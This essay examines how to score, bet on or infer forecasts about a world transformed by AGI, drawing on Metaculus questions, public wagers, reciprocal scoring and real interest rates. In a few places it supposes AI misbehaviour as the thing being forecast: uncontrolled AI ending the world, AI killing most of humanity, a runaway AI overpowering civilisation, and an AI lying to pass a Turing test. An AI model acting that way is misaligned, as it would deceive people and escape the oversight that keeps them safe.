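In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, ran a worldbuilding contest that asked entrants to describe the world of 2045. Entrants had to assume that AGI had existed for at least five years, that there had been no major war or other global catastrophe, that the great powers were in an uneasy balance, and that the future looked bright. They wrote a year-by-year timeline and two short stories about a day in somebody's life, and answered questions about how their world worked.

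The organisers did not say in the rules how likely this world was. One of them said they wanted a scenario that was interesting but not too interesting, and kept much else as it is now so as to vary one thing at a time. He accepted that this might understate the effects of AGI, but pointed out that Metaculus forecasters then gave about a 20% chance that superintelligence would take more than five years to follow AGI. They therefore gave about an 80% chance to a shorter gap, and the contest gave entrants little reason to explore that case because it specified a fairly familiar world five years after AGI.

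Writing a story about the future can reveal missing connections between predictions, although a story can't be given a Brier score. The list includes a $100 billion company run entirely by AI by 2035 and a doubling of world output by 2040, but both predictions can be made without specifying who owns the company or who buys the output. Someone writing about an ordinary day in 2045 has to decide whether the main character has a job and, if she doesn't, who pays her rent.

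## How forecasts about a transformed world can be scored or paid

People who forecast life after a singularity, unlike those who forecast next year's inflation, can't count on getting a score or on caring about it when it comes. By the time the answer is known, the forecasting site may have closed, the forecaster may be dead, or people may be so rich that a prize means nothing to them.

### Scoring only the worlds that survive

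Suppose a forecaster states a probability q for an event X, and let R mean that somebody is still around to score the answer. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is

P(R) · [P(X|R)(1 − q)² + (1 − P(X|R))q²].

As with annulled conditional questions, the expected penalty is smallest when q is the conditional probability P(X|R), but here the organisers want P(X). If X is human extinction, P(X|R) is zero because nobody would be left to score the forecast. Even a forecaster who thinks extinction is 60% likely therefore minimises the expected penalty by reporting zero.

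Forecasters still have reason to be honest when their forecasts might not be scored, as long as the chance of scoring doesn't depend on the outcome. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) gives the example of experts who predict whether ten studies will replicate, when researchers may repeat only one of them. The experts should be honest about all ten because any of them might be chosen. But suppose a manager asks an adviser to estimate the risk that the firm will go bankrupt this quarter, and will pay for the estimate after the quarter ends. The adviser does best to say zero, because the firm will pay only if it survives.

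Most cases lie in between. Let p be the forecaster's true probability for X, and let w be the chance of scoring if X happens divided by the chance if it doesn't. Bayes' theorem gives the best report as

q = p·w / (p·w + 1 − p).

The best report is p if w is 1 and zero if w is 0. For example, if a forecaster gives a world war a 30% chance, and the site has a 10% chance of surviving if there is a war and a 90% chance if there isn't, then w is 1/9 and the best report is 4.5%.

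This problem arose in a Metaculus question about whether Metaculus itself would exist in 2030. A note on the question, quoted by a reader in an Astral Codex Ten comment thread, warned that 99% was the best answer for collecting points "no matter of the real probability", since forecasters couldn't lose points if the site no longer existed. The note still asked people to predict in good faith. In November 2024 the Metaculus forecast was 95%, so at least some forecasters were passing up points.

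Extinction questions, by contrast, reward the lowest forecast. A forecaster pointed this out in a comment on Metaculus' question about extinction by 2100, and readers of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* debated whether it mattered. One reader put the chance that Metaculus exists in 2100 at 6%, the chance that a given user is alive then at 1%, and the chance that the user would still care at 15%. The product is about one in 10,000. The reward for a dishonest zero is so unlikely to matter that even a slight wish to be accurate outweighs it. The forecasts stayed above zero. The version weighted by track record put the chance that AI kills at least 95% of people by 2100 at 1.56% in June 2022 and 3.39% in September 2023.

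This defence gets weaker as the date gets closer. Many of the people who gave a median of 1% for extinction within five years of AGI may still be using the site in the 2030s, so the points for wrongly forecasting zero are worth something to them. The published figures don't show how many of them answered with the points in mind.

### Winnings that lose their value

Money causes a similar distortion even if everybody lives. Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if a singularity makes the world very rich by 2040. A trader thinks this 50% likely, but expects to be so rich in that case that an extra dollar will be worth only a fifth as much as it is now. At a price of $50, the ticket gains $50 in the rich world, worth $10 in today's terms, and loses the full $50 in the ordinary one. The expected result is

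0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $50 = −$20.

The formula for q also gives the trader's break-even price, with w now standing for the relative value of a dollar. When w = 0.2, this price is $16.67. If every trader believed the chance was 50%, the market would settle at that price, and an outsider would read it as a 17% chance.

The distortion can also go the other way. Someone who owns no shares and expects to lose her job to machines may need money more after a singularity than before it. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to her after one, her break-even price is $66.67. So nobody can correct the market price for this effect without a view of who will be rich or poor after a singularity, which is one of the things people would want the market to forecast.

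Long delays are a problem for any prediction market. In early 2021, a contract on the betting site Polymarket gave a 6% chance that Donald Trump would be president on 31 March, although Joe Biden had already taken office. Commenters at Astral Codex Ten estimated that a trader who bet against Trump would keep only 2% to 4% after fees, in return for leaving money for two months on a new site that might fail. A question about 2049 offers a much worse return. If the market gives an event a 20% chance and a trader is certain it won't happen, she can pay $80 now for $100 in 23 years, which is about 1% a year. She would earn more in a savings account, so the wrong price can persist.

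### Paying the pessimist first

*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out the terms of a bet on whether AI that nobody controls will end the world by 1 January 2030. The economist Bryan Caplan, who bet that it won't, paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start of 2017. If the world has not ended this way by the deadline, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation. Yudkowsky got the money first because he could not collect winnings after the world ended.

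Yudkowsky wrote the rules of his bet with Caplan. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still walking on the Earth's surface. He also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control. Nobody may argue that the world has secretly ended and that everyone is living in a simulation. Caplan would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect whatever ended it.

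The bet is weaker evidence of the two men's probabilities than it seems, because it is effectively a loan that Yudkowsky needn't repay if the world ends. If he could otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation, the $200 due in 2030 is worth about $155 in 2017, and he gains on average if he thinks the end is more than 35% likely. Caplan gains if he thinks it less likely than that. Caplan thought he was mainly betting that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would stay below 5.5%, the rate that doubles money in 13 years. Yudkowsky also had a reason unrelated to profit. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky asked him to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit this talent to keep the world from being destroyed.

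Prepayment also has drawbacks. The pessimist benefits only by spending the money before the world ends, and the optimist has to trust that someone who expected no future will have $200 left in 2030. If they protect the optimist by locking the repayment away, the pessimist can't spend that money. If AI makes everybody rich instead of killing them, the pessimist can easily repay $200, so the terms favor the pessimist in either kind of singularity.

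*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second bet, in which Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250 in return for $500 on the same date, with the same inflation adjustment. This time the money doubles in less than four years. At 2% interest, the bet is worth taking for Colburn only if he thinks the end of the world is more than about 46% likely. Nobody else had offered to take the bet in the nine years between, and Caplan has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years. He takes this as a sign that they don't really believe it. That conclusion is too quick, because someone who gives doom a 50% chance also expects a 50% chance of having to repay the debts, and no bank lends much to someone because they expect the world to end.

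### Betting on an earlier sign

People can avoid many of these difficulties by betting on something that should happen before a singularity, while money and institutions still work. Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor did this in 2002. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes a Turing test by the end of 2029, and the winner's chosen charity gets the money. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the wager.

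Alan Turing left most details of his test open, so *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) supplies them:

- A committee of three chooses three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Kurzweil and Kapor or their stand-ins fill two of the committee's seats and agree on the third member.
- Each judge chats by text with the computer and with each of the three foils, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
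- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the foils.

Even a perfect imitation could fail the ranking rule, because the judges would rank all four at random and often put the computer in the lower half. But Kurzweil needs only one pass, and he can call for a test before 2029 if he raises the money.

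Computers already pass shorter tests. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, nearly 500 people each chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then had to pick the person. They mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time. A replication used 15-minute chats. GPT-4.5 had been told to play a particular character, and without that instruction the figure fell to 36%. It succeeded more by imitating human tone and mistakes than by showing what it knew.

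GPT-4.5 is several generations old, so today's models would presumably do better, though two hours with a suspicious judge is a much harder test than fifteen minutes. Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters about the bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 the 525 who had answered gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. In July 2025, the price in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* was only 60%. That market counts a win only if the Long Now Foundation announces one. Traders in another market, *AGI When?*, thought that one of the two men might concede. One trader argued that Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules, because no company will train an AI to lie as well as the test requires.

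A bet on an early sign is useful only if the sign remains a good indicator of what people care about. In 2002, a computer that could pass for a person seemed likely to be about as intelligent as one. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet nobody has won this wager, and a machine far beyond human ability could fail the test by answering too well. Whoever wins in 2029, the result will be little evidence of how near a singularity is.

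An August 2026 bet uses a more directly economic measure. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records that the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. At these 4-to-1 odds, MacAskill's side can expect to make money only if the event is more than 20% likely.

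The bet pays out as soon as official figures show the growth, which largely avoids the problem of worthless winnings. If everyone is 15% richer and the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion, each dollar won is still worth 87 cents in today's terms, and the break-even probability rises only from 20% to 22%. It would rise much further for a bettor who also owned a lot of AI shares. MacAskill has arranged for his winnings to go to work on AI safety and similar risks. If a dollar spent on that work does twice as much good in a world of explosive growth, his break-even probability falls to 11%. If it is too late for such work by then, the bet would not be worthwhile for him at any odds.

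The bet's terms do not cover extinction. A bettor who expects AI to kill everyone before the growth shows up in the statistics would lose under those terms even if they were right, and no one would be alive to collect the winnings.

### Predicting other forecasters

Organisers who can't wait to learn the truth can pay people for predicting each other's answers. In the simplest scheme, two people get a reward when their answers match. This rewards guessing the majority opinion and gives an expert no reason to reveal what only she knows. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx should write only "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species.

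Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a better version in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organisers randomly divide forecasters into groups and pay them according to how close their group's median forecast comes to another group's. The median of many forecasts is usually more accurate than a single forecast, so a forecaster's best guess at another skilled group's median may also be their best guess at the truth. Random assignment also makes it harder for forecasters to agree on answers in advance.

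The researchers tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who each made ten forecasts. They scored one group against what happened, gave a second group no reward for accuracy, and told a third that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters. The third group was as accurate as the first, and both were more accurate than the group without a reward. In a second study, the researchers used reciprocal scoring to estimate how many Covid-19 deaths different policies would prevent. No later event can settle that question, because nobody observes what would have happened under the policies a government didn't choose.

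In the first study, as Lehmann points out, participants were predicting the forecasts of a reference team of superforecasters who were scored against real outcomes, which tied the experiment indirectly to those outcomes. But on a question about extinction, the reference team could not be scored this way, and the groups would be predicting each other's forecasts.

Reciprocal scoring rewards two groups for a mistaken belief if they both hold it. In the 2022 tournament on extinction risk, the experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. An expert who believed 3% but was paid for matching the superforecasters would have earned more by reporting 0.38%. If experts had done this, the two medians would have agreed, and a reader might have taken the agreement as evidence for the lower figure. Reporting 3% would have made financial sense only for an expert who expected the superforecasters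 to adopt that figure too.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes of this kind and concluded that he could not yet recommend any for practical use, because the evidence is thin and most are too complicated for participants to follow. But in one encouraging experiment he describes, scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts improved their accuracy about unlikely events as much as the Brier score did. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want to use reciprocal scoring alongside ordinary scores, so that forecasters also build up a record on questions whose outcomes can be checked.

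A market could also pay forecasters according to what people believe later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander suggests a second market that pays out on the price of a first market at a fixed future date. He designed it to help separate causes from correlations in markets about elections, but it would also shorten the wait for payment. A forecast about 2045 could pay out in 2028, based on the first market's price then. Traders in 2028 would have two more years of information about AI. But they would still have little reason to price extinction honestly, and the earlier forecasters would be paid partly for predicting that bias.

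### A forecast from the bond market

Investors stake large sums on the distant future without being asked for a forecast. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real interest rates would rise if investors expected either kind of singularity.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save, because they would be giving up money when they need it in order to have more when they don't. They would rather borrow. Everyone can't borrow at once, so the interest rate has to rise until enough people are willing to lend. People who expect to be dead in ten years have no reason to save either, with the same effect on the rate. In the simplest model,

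r = ρ + g/σ,

where r is the real interest rate, g the growth rate of consumption and ρ people's impatience, which includes the risk of dying before they can spend their savings. The number σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, close to what rich countries have now. Growth of 30% gives 31%. Economists' usual values for σ run from 0.2 to 2, and even at 2 the second figure would be 16%.

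Chow and colleagues' evidence comes from bonds whose payments rise with inflation and from surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. Real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth, and higher rates also tended to come before faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. The data include no growth rates near 30%, so applying the result to a singularity means extrapolating far beyond them. Chow and colleagues don't recommend using share prices instead. Fast growth raises profits but also raises the interest rate that makes future profits worth less today, and fear of extinction lowers share prices, so a boom in AI shares doesn't clearly indicate when a singularity would happen.

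In the original online version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

A third explanation is that the signal is weak unless investors are nearly certain that growth will explode. When they are unsure, bond prices depend mostly on the futures in which people stay relatively poor, because a dollar matters more to them there. Suppose the real rate is normally 2%, but investors see a 50% chance that growth explodes in twenty years and pushes the rate to 31% for the ten years after that. A promise of $1 in thirty years is worth 55 cents today without the explosion and about 5 cents with it. The average is 30 cents, which corresponds to a thirty-year rate of 4.1%. If investors were certain of the explosion, the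 rate would be 10.9%.

So an even chance of the greatest boom in history would add only about two percentage points to interest rates. On the same assumptions, a 14% chance of extinction within the thirty years would add half a point, and ordinary causes such as heavier government borrowing can do the same. Low rates are good evidence that investors don't consider a singularity almost certain, but they don't show clearly whether investors put the chance at 2% or 15%.

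Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues assume that a richer person gets less from each extra dollar. This is more plausible if growth means more of the same goods, such as a tenth coat, than if it brings new ones, such as a drug that adds twenty healthy years. Someone who expects to be able to buy that drug in 2040 has a strong reason to save for it. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep the value of an extra dollar high and leave interest rates where they are. They also accept that rates might not move if people care only about how much they have relative to others, since a boom that enriched everyone equally would then leave nobody more satisfied. In either case, the expectation of extinction should still raise rates.

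It is also unclear who would correct the market if it were wrong. A trader who expects a singularity can borrow at today's low rate, but if she has to wait for the event to profit, the money will be of little use because she will already be rich or dead. She makes useful money only if other investors come to agree with her beforehand, which would push rates up and let her close the trade at a gain. This could happen well before any singularity, so the objection only partly weakens the argument from markets. But it means long-term rates reflect both what investors expect to happen and what they expect other investors to believe in the next few years.

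For a rough comparison, suppose all investors accepted the August 2026 growth bet's 20% chance that, by 2033, there will be a year in which growth is 15% instead of the usual 2%. In the same simple model, where the value of a dollar falls in proportion to income, that would raise a seven-year real rate by about a third of a percentage point. A bond trader could therefore agree with MacAskill's side about the odds and still think today's rates are normal.

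### Deciding that it has happened

All these methods except reciprocal scoring and bond prices need someone to decide what happened. On Manifold, the question *How many years until the singularity?* (2022) counts the years from December 2022 until "a recursively self-improving AI outpowers the combined might of human civilization". Its creator promises only to try to close it. The 47 traders expected 23 years, or the end of 2045.

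The wording doesn't specify how to measure an AI's power against civilisation's. One trader asked about an AI that is immensely powerful but stays under human control, and was told that only a "runaway" singularity counts. That seems to exclude the outcome that most AI companies say they are working towards, so a trader who expects that outcome in 2028 should still bet on a late date. The scale stops at 100 years, and one trader advised anybody who expects a longer wait to buy the highest answer and leave a comment.

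The market's creator would have to resolve it and pay out play money while an AI was overpowering humanity, so traders have little reason to trade for that payout. They can profit earlier by buying when the expected date looks too late to them and selling when others change their minds. The 23-year figure is therefore best read as a guess about what future traders will think.

Precise rules don't prevent such trouble, even in real-money markets on ordinary events. Alexander describes a market in which traders had bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared in a jacket that some newspapers called a suit and others didn't. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency vote on disputed answers, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their holdings to the winners, so they are paid for matching the majority, as in the game with the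 lynx. The voters changed sides several times before deciding that it wasn't a suit. Another market defined an invasion of Venezuela as an offensive meant to control territory, so the answer was still "no" after American forces bombed the country and captured its president. Alexander thinks nobody can specify every possible state of the world in advance.

The parties to the growth bet tried harder than most to define its terms. They named the official data series and specified growth over the previous peak, so that a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't count. Output per head counts only humans, even if statisticians later add AIs to the population. A result between 14.5% and 15.5% has to wait for the government's third estimate, and if the series disappears, a neutral arbiter decides the outcome. The bettors put no money aside, so payment depends on their honour.

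These rules settle nearly every case, but they tie the bet to official statistics, so Moll and Ho win if AI's benefits come mainly as free services that measured output leaves out. Caplan and the AI policy researcher Holden Karnofsky relied on judgment instead for a $5,000 bet that runs to 2044. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky can win through a dramatic change for the better or for the worse. One way is a fourfold rise in real global output, "conceptually, as opposed to officially", which can include free goods that the statistics miss. Caplan judges whether this condition has been met, so he would have to rule against himself for Karnofsky to win that way.
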